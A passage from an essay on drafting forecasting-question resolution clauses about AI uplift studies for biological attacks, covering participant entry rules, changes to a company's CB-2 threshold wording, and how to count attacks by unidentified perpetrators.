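> If at least 80% of the people in each group meet the entry rule, the whole trial counts. Otherwise, only results for people who meet the rule count, and only if the researchers planned to report those results separately.

If at least 80% of participants must fit the question's description of the attacker, the other 20% would need an average gain of 50 points to produce a 10-point overall gain by themselves. This requirement would exclude RAND's 2024 study, whose teams mixed people with different backgrounds, but not OpenAI's separate results for students and experts.

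Specifying the attacker's background or experience would also limit what a forecaster could take from Zhang and colleagues' study. A forecaster could use only the humanities group's results for a question limited to people without a scientific background. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, says that some people in each group had experience evaluating or prompting AI models. A forecaster therefore could not use either group's results for a question about people new to AI unless the researchers had planned to report newcomers' results separately.

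Questions that depend on a company's threshold need a clause for changes in its wording:

> This question uses the wording of CB-2 on the day the question opened, quoted above. If the company changes the wording, the resolver applies the old wording to the evidence the company publishes, and annuls the question if that evidence isn't enough.

Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them in 2026. Not every version changed the biological thresholds, but anyone writing a two-year question should expect at least one rewrite. An author who wants to predict the company's behaviour can choose the opposite rule and use whatever CB-2 means at the time. The author has to state this in the question, because Metaculus treats a named source as a guide to the true answer unless told otherwise.

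The four model questions don't depend on real attacks, but a forecaster may want companion questions that do. Those need a clause for attackers whom nobody identifies:

> An attack counts towards a population only if a court or the investigating authority publishes, within two years, a finding about who carried it out. Attacks without such a finding count as unidentified. The sophistication of an attack isn't evidence of who did it.

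The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters would count as unidentified, because the investigation was still unresolved when Bruce Ivins died in 2008. A longer time limit would cover more cases but delay the answer.

Attacks by unidentified attackers should stay in the total. Suppose that of ten attacks, novices carried out three, non-novices carried out three, and unidentified attackers carried out four. The novices' share is between 30% and 70%, so the resolver can't determine whether novices carried out most of the attacks and should annul a question that asks this. Leaving out the four attacks by unidentified attackers would give a share of 50%, but that figure would probably be too high, because skilled attackers are better at avoiding identification.
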